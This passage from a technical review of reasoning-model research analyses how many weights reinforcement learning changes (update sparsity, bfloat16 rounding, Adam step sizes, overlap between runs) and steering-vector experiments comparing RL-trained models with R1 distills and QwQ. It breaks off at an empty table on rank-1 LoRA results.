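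Anyone can download the weights of gpt-oss and OLMo 3 and read their raw traces, so lack of access doesn't explain the gaps for these models. Researchers could start with receiver heads, which would need the least compute because they take one pass per trace. In OLMo 3, they could run the same traces through every checkpoint from the base model onwards, which would show whether SFT or RL sharpens these heads, if either does. The Qwen and Llama distills gave opposite results on whether the heads sharpen at all.

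## How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Researchers can also compare two checkpoints of a model without running it, by counting how many stored weights differ. If RL changed very few of a model's weights, the trained model would probably rely on mechanisms it already had, and findings about the model before RL would largely still apply. Two studies from 2025 found that RL leaves many weights unchanged, but they disagree about how many and why. Much of the disagreement comes from the number format in which developers store the weights.

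### Unchanged weights after RL and after SFT

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published checkpoints from before and after a training stage. They measured update sparsity, the share of weights that the stage leaves the same:

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0,\theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\lVert \theta^1-\theta^0 \rVert_0}{n}$$

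Here $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the weights before and after training, $n$ is the number of weights, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries. If training changes 230 of 1,000 weights, the update sparsity is 77%. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two stored values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001.

In ten comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning (RL), between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% were unchanged after more than 8,000 RL steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. Six of the ten comparisons involve preference tuning, so "RL" here covers more than RL with verifiable rewards. In the four where the model learned from its own attempts, 68.5% to 86.0% of the weights stayed the same.

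The proportion of weights that changed was similar in all layers except the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The update matrices also had nearly full rank, averaging 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it acts along. High rank is only weak evidence that the change was spread across many directions, because a matrix with a single non-zero entry in each row and column already has full rank. Changes scattered over 20% of the entries would almost always have full rank too, even if a few directions accounted for most of the update's size.

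Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether training only the changed weights could match full training. They trained a model fully, recorded which weights had changed, and then retrained from the starting checkpoint on the same data with the gradients of all other weights set to zero. They did this with DPO, a preference-tuning method, and with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps. The retrained models did slightly better than the fully trained ones. With DPO, they averaged 41.9% against 40.3% over five benchmarks, and with PRIME, they scored 72.2% against 69.8% on MATH-500.

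The retrained and fully trained models matched in 94.0% of their weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the two procedures produce nearly the same model, but the frozen weights were guaranteed to match. If about 80% of the weights were frozen, as their analysis of PRIME implies, then only about half of the retrained weights ended at the same value. The finding that freezing most of the model didn't reduce accuracy is more convincing, though it doesn't show that these were the only weights that would have worked.

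To find the cause, they also removed gradient clipping and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which barely changed the sparsity of a GRPO run (68.8% against 69.8%). The training text made a much larger difference. SFT on correct answers the model had written itself left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while preference tuning on text unlike the model's own left only 6.8% unchanged in one model and 7.7% in another. By this account, RL changes few weights because it trains on text the model already tends to write.

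### What bfloat16 hides

Developers publish most open weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that uses 7 bits for a number's digits (the mantissa). The format therefore has only 128 values between one power of two and the next. Between 0.0625 and 0.125, the possible values of a weight are 0.0625/128, or about 0.00049, apart. The spacing is finer for smaller weights, at about 0.0000076 near 0.001.

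If RL moves a weight near 0.1 by 0.000001 per step, the stored value changes only after roughly 244 steps in the same direction. By then the total movement exceeds 0.000244, about half the spacing between representable values. A weight near 0.001 needs only about four such steps. Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, so the small steps add up. But if some of them cancel, a weight can move throughout training and still have the same stored value at the end.

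The tolerance of 0.00001 adds a separate error. For a weight near 0.001, the smallest change that bfloat16 can store is 0.0000076. This is below the tolerance, so the test counts a weight that changed by this amount as unchanged. For weights already in bfloat16, this is the only kind of error the tolerance can cause, so the figures that depend on it are upper limits on how many weights stayed the same.

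In their appendix, Mukherjee and colleagues tightened the tolerance to 0.00000001. The 96.0% figure, which is for a 7B model called Eurus, fell to 71.8%, and the figure for a Mistral model trained with PPO fell from 80.8% to 52.5%. The figure for DeepSeekMath 7B barely changed, from 68.5% to 68.1%. The appendix doesn't include R1-Zero, but judging by the other models, R1-Zero's 86.0% could be almost exact or nearly 30 points too high.

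Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one. (They are a different group from the Zhu and colleagues who steered models without reasoning training.) They count a weight $w$ and its later value $\hat{w}$ as unchanged if

$$|\hat{w} - w| \le 0.001 \cdot \max(|w|, |\hat{w}|)$$

Two different bfloat16 numbers always differ by more than 0.39%, so a threshold of 0.1% accepts them as equal only if they are identical.

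This correction lowers the share of weights counted as unchanged in two RL runs. Using the old tolerance, *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 77.4% of weights unchanged in DeepScaleR, a maths model, and 70.3% in DeepCoder, a coding model. With the exact test, Zhu and colleagues found 53.8% and 45.5%.

### Figures by model family

The table gives Zhu and colleagues' results. The RL runs are mostly the work of outside groups that started from a public Qwen model.

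| Starting model | Training stage | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | SFT that produced R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL, five runs | 36.3% to 53.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RL | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after that SFT | RL | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | RL, two runs | 79.7%, 79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | RL | 68.3% |
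| Qwen3-4B | RL | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RL | 91.7% |

Distillation changed more than 97% of the 1.5B model's weights, and the RL that followed changed about half to two thirds. The sparse weight changes in these models therefore come from RL, not distillation. The most useful comparison is on Qwen3-14B-Base, because the SFT and RL runs started from the same weights and reached similar math scores.

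The difference between SFT and RL isn't always this clear. Wu and colleagues found 60.4% of the weights unchanged in MiniMath, a model made by SFT from the 1.5B distill, but only 46.5% unchanged in one RL run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both figures use the old tolerance, so the exact values are probably lower.

The RL figures also provide little evidence about how Alibaba made Qwen3, because Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B had already been through Alibaba's reasoning training. The 91.7% comes from a further RL run on a finished reasoning model. Of these RL measurements, only the one for R1-Zero covers a developer's training of its own large reasoning model from the base model.

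It isn't clear why the unchanged share is about 80% for Qwen3-8B-Base and about half that for the 1.5B distill. The distill's two lowest figures, 36.3% and 38.4%, come from NVIDIA's ProRL models. The ProRL run that Zhu and colleagues describe lasted more than 3,000 steps on a mixture of tasks. Mukherjee and colleagues saw the unchanged share fall across checkpoints of a PRIME run and level off near 80%, and Wu and colleagues saw a gradual decline in two models trained with PPO. Run length could therefore explain part of the gap. Model size could too, since Mukherjee and colleagues found that preference tuning left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in Tulu 3 8B and 95.2% in Tulu 3 70B.

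The number of changed weights is also a poor measure of how much a model's internal representations changed. The backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues studied was similar in base Llama and its R1 distill. If distillation changed the Llama weights as widely as it changed those of the 1.5B Qwen model, the direction stayed similar even though nearly every weight changed.

### The three-gate theory

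Zhu and colleagues explain the sparsity by three limits on each RL update, which they call gates. The first is a limit on how much the model's output can change. Common RL algorithms cap how far one update may move the probability of a token, while SFT has no such cap. If $K$ is the largest KL divergence that an RL step allows, the update $\Delta$ has to satisfy approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F\, \Delta \le K$$

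The matrix $F$, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's output probabilities react to changes in the weights.

Take a model with two weights, where $F$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1, and let $K$ be 0.005. An update that changes only the first weight can move it by at most 0.01, because ½ × 100 × 0.01² = 0.005, while an update that changes only the second can move it by up to 0.1. The same limit on the output therefore lets the less sensitive weight move ten times as far.

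The geometry gate extends this to a pretrained model. A few principal directions in each weight matrix account for much of what the matrix does. Zhu and colleagues argue that the model's output is most sensitive to changes along these directions, so the KL limit steers RL updates away from them. The precision gate is the rounding to bfloat16, which hides the smallest changes and makes the remaining ones look sparse.

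This account is consistent with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that dropping the drift penalty made no difference. Zhu and colleagues also trained without that penalty, and they point out that the cap on probability changes still limits each step.

The evidence offered for the geometry gate is that, in models derived from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and the 1.5B distill, RL barely changed the principal directions of the weight matrices or their strengths, while SFT rotated the directions and altered their strengths much more. The changes were similarly small after RL on tasks with tools and after preference tuning. These results show that the RL updates were small along the directions that matter most to each matrix, whether or not the geometry gate is the reason.

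The evidence about individual weights is harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from its principal directions alone and marked the largest entries as principal weights. RL changed fewer of these than chance would predict. But entries that are large in the rebuilt matrix are usually large in the original, and in bfloat16 a large weight needs a larger update before its stored value changes. Rounding alone could produce this result, even if RL's updates were the same size for every weight.

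Their intervention on Qwen3-4B-Base has a similar problem. They rotated some of the attention matrices in two layers, which changed the weights but not the model's outputs, and then ran RL again. The overlap between the weights changed in this run and those changed in an ordinary run fell to chance in the rotated layers but stayed high in the untouched ones. Zhu and colleagues call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained geometry is the source of the pattern. However, a rotation also moves the small weights to new positions, and the same underlying update would change different entries. The overlap would therefore fall whether the pattern comes from sensitivity or from rounding.

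A better test is to freeze some of the weights during RL. Zhu and colleagues did this with the 1.5B distill and averaged its accuracy over four maths benchmarks.

| Weights free to change | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal half only | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Other half only | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Non-principal or low-magnitude weights (74%) | 56.2% | 58.4% |
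| Random choice of the same size (74%) | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training only the principal half gave the worst results, as the theory predicts. But training only the other half scored just 1.5 points or so higher, and training a random 74% of the weights scored within 1.5 points of training the selected 74%. These differences are small enough that repeated runs might change the order of some rows.

### Learning rate and precision

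The precision gate has stronger support. If rounding hides changes, larger steps should reveal them. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, and report that most of the apparent sparsity disappeared, though they give no percentage. They also cite Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), who found that 32-bit storage removes most of the sparsity but doesn't improve performance. RL had evidently changed most of the weights that looked unchanged, by amounts too small for bfloat16 to record. This counts against Mukherjee and colleagues' view that about 70% of the weights remain untouched throughout training.

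Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how many weights change at each training step. RL systems often generate attempts on one set of machines and train on another, so they have to send the new weights across a network repeatedly. Miahi and Belilovsky wanted to send only the weights whose bfloat16 value had changed. They trained five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using GRPO for 400 steps. Each step left about 99% of the bfloat16 values unchanged, although about 99% of the weights had received a non-zero gradient.

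The explanation is Adam, the optimiser that nearly all developers use. Adam divides each weight's recent average gradient by that gradient's typical size, so a step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. A single step usually changes the stored value only if the step exceeds about 1/256 of the weight. At a learning rate of 0.000003, only weights below about 0.0008 in magnitude meet that condition. Between 95% and 98% of the weights in the five models are larger than that, and the median weight is between 0.010 and 0.018.

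The 99% figure covers one step, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the earlier table, which cover whole training runs. If each step changed a different 1% of the weights, 100 steps would change them all.

Miahi and Belilovsky found that sparsity depends mainly on the learning rate. In their runs, GRPO became unstable at rates above about 0.000005, and at the lower rates that work for RL, most of each step disappears in rounding. Developers typically use higher rates for SFT, so some of the gap between SFT and RL in published checkpoints may come from the learning rate rather than the type of training.

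A rough calculation shows how much sparsity rounding could produce. A weight of 0.01, about the typical size, has to move by about 0.00003 before its stored value changes. With a learning rate of 0.000001, 1,000 steps in the same direction would move it by 0.001, more than 30 times that distance. If each step went in a random direction, the weight would typically move by 0.000001 × √1000, or about 0.00003, and the stored value would stay the same about two times in three. Training with no consistent direction would therefore produce sparsity within the range that these studies report, so high sparsity alone is poor evidence that RL concentrates what it teaches in a few weights.

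This may also explain why the training text matters so much. Training on text unlike the model's own probably pushes many weights in the same direction at every step, so small changes add up. With text the model already writes, the pushes are more likely to cancel out. Adam removes most of the effect of a gradient's size, but not the effect of its consistency from step to step. The published comparisons don't separate the two influences. Doing so would require SFT and RL runs from the same base model, with the same learning rate and number of steps.

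### Whether RL runs change the same weights

Zhu and colleagues attach less importance to the number of changed weights than to their location. They compared five RL runs that started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B but used different data and, in some cases, different algorithms. If two runs change the sets of weights $A$ and $B$, their Jaccard overlap and its expected value for randomly placed changes are

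$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the shares of weights that each run changes. If both runs change 60% of the weights, chance predicts 0.36/0.84, or 0.43. In the 13th block of the network, for which Zhu and colleagues give figures, the overlap was 0.55 to 0.60 depending on the matrix, against chance values of 0.37 to 0.47.

At 60% density, an overlap of 0.58 means that about 73% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 60% expected by chance. The runs tend to change the same weights, but a good part of each run's changes are its own. Similarly, when Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the random seed of a DPO run, about 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

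The chance value assumes that every weight is equally likely to change, which isn't true in bfloat16. Suppose half of the weights are small and change in 90% of runs, and the other half are large and change in 30%. Each run then changes 60% of the weights. In two runs with nothing else in common, 45% of the weights would change in both and 75% in at least one, so the Jaccard overlap would be 0.60, about what Zhu and colleagues observed. Differences in weight size could therefore account for the whole effect, and a fair baseline would have to control for size.

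Zhu and colleagues also observed a pattern that is harder to explain this way. The changed weights form stripes along rows or columns of the matrices, and in an RL run on the 1.5B distill the peaks and troughs lay in the same places after 240, 720 and 1,200 steps. The stripes might appear because some whole rows contain smaller weights than others, but the paper's figures don't settle this. A Llama 8B and a Mistral 24B model also show stripes after RL. Weight positions in separately pretrained models don't correspond, so the changes could recur across families only as a similar pattern, not in the same positions.

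Wu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested whether averaging the weights of two RL-trained models can combine them, as it often does after SFT. Averaging two maths models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave a model that scored 63.0% on a maths benchmark, below both the pair's mean score of 76.3% and the starting model's 71.5%. Averaging two SFT models from the same start gave 71.9%, well above their mean of 58.5%. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the direction of the updates. In two pairs of RL runs, the cosine similarity between the updates was near zero in almost every layer.

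Zhu and colleagues measure whether two runs change the same weights, while Wu and colleagues measure whether the runs change them in the same direction. If one run changes four weights by +1, +1, −1 and −1, and another changes the same four by +1, −1, −1 and +1, their Jaccard overlap is 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.

Wu and colleagues found that 11.5% of all weights changed in both 7B maths models, whereas about 3.3% would have if the two runs had changed weights independently. In nearly half of these shared positions, the two runs moved the weight in opposite directions, about as often as expected by chance.

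However, RL runs don't always move weights in opposite directions. The same team trained DeepScaleR and DeepCoder from the 1.5B distill. Both runs changed the same 18.5% of the weights, against about 6.7% expected by chance, and moved only about one in ten of these in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues' general statement that RL runs find unrelated shortcuts doesn't fit this pair. Averaging the two models still cut the score on one coding benchmark from 36.6% for DeepCoder alone to 15.2%, so conflicting directions can't be the only reason merging fails. All these counts use the old tolerance, so they leave out many changes to the smallest weights.

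### What public checkpoints allow

To isolate the effect of RL, a researcher needs the weights from immediately before and after it. The table shows which models have both sets of weights and what the four studies measured.

| Model | Comparison that public weights allow | What it isolates | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Base model to final model | RL | 86.0%, with the old tolerance |
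| DeepSeek-R1 | Base model to final model | Two SFT and two RL stages combined | Not measured |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Base model to distill | SFT on R1's traces | 2.8% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Base model to final model | RL | Not measured |
| OLMo 3 Think | Each stage to the next | SFT, preference tuning and RL separately | Not measured |
| Smaller Qwen3 models | Base model to final model | SFT and on-policy distillation combined | Not measured |
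| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5 to final model | SFT and RL combined | Not measured |
| gpt-oss | None, since OpenAI released only the final weights | Nothing | Cannot be measured |

Comparing QwQ's weights with Qwen2.5's would give almost no information about how many weights RL changed, because the comparison includes changes from both SFT and RL. Suppose SFT changed 95% of the weights and RL then changed a random 30%. About 96.5% of the weights would differ between the two models. If RL had changed a random 5% instead, about 95.3% would differ, little more than one percentage point lower.

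OLMo 3 is the best candidate for a clean measurement in a family that Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't train. The closest existing figures are for Tulu 3, an earlier set of models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama. At the tightest tolerance Mukherjee and colleagues tried, preference tuning left 76.0% of the weights unchanged in the 8B version and 87.6% in the 70B version. The same calculation on OLMo 3 would also give a figure for RL, and it needs only enough storage for two checkpoints. OLMo 3.1 had a longer RL run, so it could show whether the unchanged share keeps falling as RL continues. The comparison would mean more if the researcher also reported the learning rate, the number of steps and how far the weights moved, since the unchanged share depends on all three.

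## What training recipe does to the mechanism: Open-Reasoner-Zero, the R1 distills and QwQ

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff et al., ICML 2026) investigates whether training gave a model new abilities or only taught it to use abilities its base model already had, which counting changed weights can't show. The method leaves the base model's weights unchanged and steers it with vectors. If a few vectors let the base model solve nearly as many problems as its reasoning version, it must already have had most of the skills. The paper applies this test to four Open-Reasoner-Zero models (trained on reward alone), four R1 distills and QwQ-32B. The results differ sharply by training recipe, but some of the difference probably comes from the method.

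### A base model that writes and a reasoning model that steers

The researchers first sorted the reasoning model's sentences into types. They collected about 430,000 sentences from traces on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, averaged the residual stream over each sentence, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. The autoencoder had only 5 to 15 features, compared with the usual thousands, and at most three were active for any sentence, so each feature had to represent a broad kind of reasoning step. A language model named the features, for example "Problem Decomposition" or "Performing Calculations".

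The types are reasonably stable. When the researchers retrained the autoencoder for the 7B Open-Reasoner-Zero model five times, an average of 93% of the features in one run had a close match in another. A person who named the same model's 15 types without seeing the automatic names agreed with them fully on eight, partly on six and not at all on one.

Next, they trained one steering vector per type in the base model. The reasoning model wrote solutions to 9,794 questions, about half of them from the MATH dataset, and the base model read each solution and predicted every next token. Wherever its top prediction differed from the token in the solution, the researchers used the autoencoder to label the position with a type. They then trained the vectors to make the solution's token more probable at these positions. If $h$ is the base model's residual stream and $c$ is the type, steering gives

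$$h' = h + \alpha(h, c)\,V_c$$

Here $V_c$ is the vector for that type, and $\alpha \geq 0$ is a strength that a small network calculates from $h$. The network can change the strength of the push but not its direction.

Finally, the base model solves new problems while the reasoning model processes the same text. The reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add and when, but the base model generates all the text.

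In one example, the task is to find the largest value of |a| + |b| + |c|, given that |ax² + bx + c| is at most 1 for every x between 0 and 1. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, got it wrong. When steered with vectors trained on the 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero model, it first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and reached the right answer, 17. Steering affected about 12% of its tokens.

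The measure of success is the gap recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{hybrid}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{base}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{reasoning}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{base}}}$$

On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, the steered base model (the "hybrid") 95.5% and the 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero model 97.2%. The hybrid therefore recovered 94% of the gap, or 26.0 of 27.7 points.

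### Results for nine pairs

The researchers tested the models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and 1,000 other problems from the MATH dataset. The four Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs recovered about 76% of the gap on average, and the distills about 11%. However, the 12 individual figures for the distills average 8.5%. The average rises to about 11% if the third benchmark is left out or QwQ is counted as a distill. QwQ recovered 29%, 14% and 16% on the three benchmarks, much closer to the distills than to Open-Reasoner-Zero.

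The table gives the share of tokens that the researchers steered and the type of step they steered most often.

| Reasoning model | Base model | Tokens steered, GSM8K | Tokens steered, MATH-500 | Most-steered type, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.1% | 5.9% | Algebraic manipulation (36%) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.8% | 4.9% | Substitution and computation (19%) |
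| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9% | 5.9% | Stepwise analysis (29%) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 11.5% | 12.2% | Performing calculations (37%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8% | 12.0% | Metacognitive self-prompts (23%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 12.5% | Restating the question (23%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 15.0% | 12.9% | Restating the problem (82%) |
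| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 23.3% | 23.4% | Evaluating expressions (41%) |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 28.6% | 22.7% | Arithmetic steps (27%) |

The base models paired with distills received about twice as much steering as those paired with Open-Reasoner-Zero but gained far less from it, so too little steering can't explain their low scores.

QwQ's position between the two groups fits what is known about its training. Alibaba says that some of the rewards in QwQ's RL came from a general reward model. According to a Hugging Face comment that quotes the Qwen team's launch post, the team "began with a cold-start checkpoint" and used outcome-based rewards in RL. DeepSeek used "cold start" for the SFT examples it gave R1 before RL. If Alibaba meant the same thing, QwQ learned to imitate reasoning before RL. Venhoff and colleagues classed QwQ as RL-trained in their 2025 version and gave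 it its own category, SFT plus RL, in 2026.

Venhoff and colleagues interpret the results as showing that RL mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. They also say their vectors may simply fit distilled models badly, which could explain the results. The paper's history gives good reason to take this second explanation seriously.

### The same pairs a year earlier

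The 2025 version used a similar method on the same four distills and QwQ, and the figures were very different.

| Reasoning model | Gap recovered, GSM8K (2025) | Gap recovered, MATH-500 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 17.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.7% | 58.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.8% | 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 57.9% | 91% |

The distills averaged about 42% across these eight figures, roughly four times the later average. QwQ's 91% was the paper's headline result, but in the 2026 version QwQ recovered at most 29% on any benchmark.

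Some of these ratios rest on very small gaps. The 81.8% for the 32B distill is 1.8 points of a 2.2-point gap. For the 1.5B distill on GSM8K, the base model scored higher than the reasoning model (83.8% against 80.8%), and steering lowered the base model's score to 80.8%. The formula would give 100% there, but the researchers entered 0%.

The method changed in at least two important ways between the 2025 and 2026 versions. The 2025 hybrid tried several steering strengths at each token and used the reasoning model's probabilities to choose which resulting token to keep. In the 2026 version, a trained network sets the strength, which gives the reasoning model much less control over the text. The 2026 figures are therefore probably the better measure of what the base model can do.

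The prompt also changed. In 2025, the base model received a chain-of-thought prompt. In 2026, it received only the question followed by "A:", so that any reasoning would have to come from the vectors. Qwen2.5-32B scored 92.6% on GSM8K with the chain-of-thought prompt and 69.5% with the bare one. If the two scores are comparable, the chain-of-thought prompt alone would recover 23.1 of the 27.7 points in the worked example, or 83% of the gap, compared with 94% for the vectors.

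A comparison across versions is rough. The 2025 paper gives Qwen2.5-32B two scores on MATH-500, 59.4% and 63.4%, in the same table. But a difference of 23 points is much larger than the 4 points between those scores, and other work suggests that a large part of such a gap is easy to close. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering one or a few autoencoder features, at the first generated token only, raised the GSM8K score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 24.5% to 73.3% under a prompt that asked for a direct answer. The model reached 79.3% when asked to think step by step. The paper tested ordinary chat models and did not compare any of them with a reasoning version.

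### What a low figure can mean

The prompt comparison also weakens the claim that distillation installs new skills. If QwQ's base score in 2026 was also 69.5%, since the base model and prompt were the same, and QwQ scored about 96%, as it did in 2025, then recovering 29% of the gap would take the hybrid to about 77%. The same base model scores 92.6% on this benchmark when asked to think step by step, so it already had the skills for most of these problems and the vectors failed to bring them out. A low gap recovered is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a missing skill.

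Several features of the experiment could make the vectors work worse for the distills and QwQ. For one, the researchers capped the training solutions at 2,048 tokens. In Yan and colleagues' runs, the Llama-8B and Qwen-14B distills averaged well over 3,000 tokens on MATH-500, so the cap probably cut off many solutions before the model rechecked its work or gave an answer.

The steering for the 14B distill also used almost exclusively two of the available types, restating the problem and "metacognitive markers", which together accounted for at least 99% of the steered positions on both benchmarks. Pushing a base model to restate the problem is unlikely to help it much with the solution. For the 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero model, by contrast, the three most-used types covered only 55% of the steering on GSM8K.

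The most important difference is probably how far each model's writing is from the base model's. Open-Reasoner-Zero started as the base model and learned from text it wrote itself, so its solutions may still resemble what the base model could write. A distill learned to write like DeepSeek-R1. A few fixed directions can plausibly make up for a small difference in writing but not a large one, even if the mathematical skill is the same.

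Recovery also grows with model size. Among the Qwen distills in the 2025 version, it rose from 17.7% at 1.5 billion parameters to about 57% at 14 and 32 billion on MATH-500. Size can't explain the gap between recipes, because the four distills are on the whole larger than the four Open-Reasoner-Zero models. But DeepSeek trained all the distills in the same way, so if distillation always installed new skills, recovery should have stayed low at every size. Either the larger base models already had more of the skills, or steering vectors are cleaner in larger models, as Venhoff and colleagues suggested in 2025. In both cases, recovery depends on the base model as well as the recipe.

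Evidence from the traces is mixed. *ReJump* (2025) represents each trace as a tree of steps with jumps between them. In most comparisons, the trees of distilled models were closer to their teacher's than to their base model's, so distillation evidently changes how a model organises its reasoning. But the distilled models had a lower success rate than their base models and solved more problems only because they generated more solutions and more varied ones. The improvement looks more like persistence than a new mathematical skill. *ReJump* also found more exploration, verification and overthinking in QwQ than in the 32B Qwen distill, though the two models' training data may differ in many ways.

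### How much depends on timing

The other half of the paper's interpretation is that RL teaches *when* to use a skill. The 2025 version tested this with three controls on QwQ and MATH-500. Besides the vectors for each type, it had a bias vector, trained on randomly chosen parts of reasoning traces to capture what such text has in common.

| Steering of Qwen2.5-32B | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
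| None | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| Bias vector, random directions in place of the trained vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| Bias vector, trained vectors of randomly chosen types | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full method | 84.4% | 91% |
| QwQ-32B itself | 86.4% | 100% |

Choosing the right type at the right moment added 6.6 points over choosing at random, which suggests that timing matters. But the bias vector alone provided nearly two thirds of the total gain, and it contains no information about which step comes next.

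Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, went further and left out timing altogether, so no reasoning model decided when to steer. They added one vector to the residual stream at every layer, at every token, and trained only these vectors by RL with verifiable rewards. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised the average score over six maths benchmarks from 14.3% to 42.9%, compared with 43.8% after RL on all the weights. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised the average from 11.7% to 25.8%, compared with 26.4% after full RL.

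This shows that the RL gain in these small models doesn't need a separate timing signal. It doesn't prove that timing is irrelevant, because the downstream layers can still respond to a constant push differently at each token.

Some of the gain is also quite superficial. Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector at one layer at a time and found that the one in Qwen's last layer mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the prompt of the unsteered model raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of what the vector achieved. In Llama the preferred word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. (The baselines of 14.3% and 11.7% are also low partly because the researchers sampled words at random according to their probabilities. When the models always chose the most likely word, they scored 24.8% and 21.5% without any steering.)

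The circuit behind the intervention also differs between the two models, though the intervention works in both. In Qwen, the vector in the second-to-last layer worked mainly through the MLP and a single attention head, while in Llama no single head accounted for the corresponding part of the effect.

Sinii and colleagues then moved the full sets of vectors between related models. They scaled the results so that 0 is no gain and 1 is the gain a model gets from its own vectors.

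| Family | Vectors from base, used in Instruct | Vectors from Instruct, used in base | Vectors from Math, used in Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.28 | No Math model |

Across the study's 14 transfers, the median transfer kept about a third of the gain. Vectors trained on a base model worked fairly well in its Instruct version, but those trained on the Instruct version kept much less of their gain in the base model. One transfer made the model perform worse than it did without steering. All these models share a pretraining lineage, so even under favourable conditions, a direction that RL finds in one model only partly transfers to another.

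### The Llama pair

The results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B seem to conflict. Ward and colleagues derived a backtracking direction from base Llama, which suggests that the base model already has something reasoning training can use. Yet in the 2026 version of the steering experiment, steering recovered almost none of the gap between these two models.

The results are compatible because that direction triggers backtracking only in the distill, and Venhoff and colleagues steered only the base model. On this account, distillation connected an existing representation to a behaviour. Neither "learning when to use a skill" nor "learning a new skill" describes that change very well.

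In the 2025 figures, the Llama hybrid recovered 56.1% of the gap on GSM8K but 3.5% on MATH-500, where the base model scored 27.8% and the distill 79.8%. Steering could apparently get base Llama to work through easy problems step by step, but not to solve hard ones.

The experiment is also a weak test of backtracking. In the 2026 version, the three most-steered types for the Llama pair were restating the question, arithmetic, and calculation steps, which together made up about 60% of the steering. If Llama falls short because it doesn't reconsider, this steering may not have addressed the problem.

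### How small a change distillation needs

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, restricted the size of the training change instead of the amount of steering. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it. At rank 1, the addition is the product of two vectors:

$$W' = W + b\,a^{\top}$$

For each token, the model takes the dot product of the matrix's input with $a$, which gives a single number, and adds that multiple of $b$ to the output. The researchers put these adapters on seven matrices in each of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so 448 numbers per token determine the whole change. They trained the adapters by SFT on 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces and compared the result with ordinary SFT of all the weights on the same data.

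| Benchmark | Starting model | Rank-1 adapter | Full SFT | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
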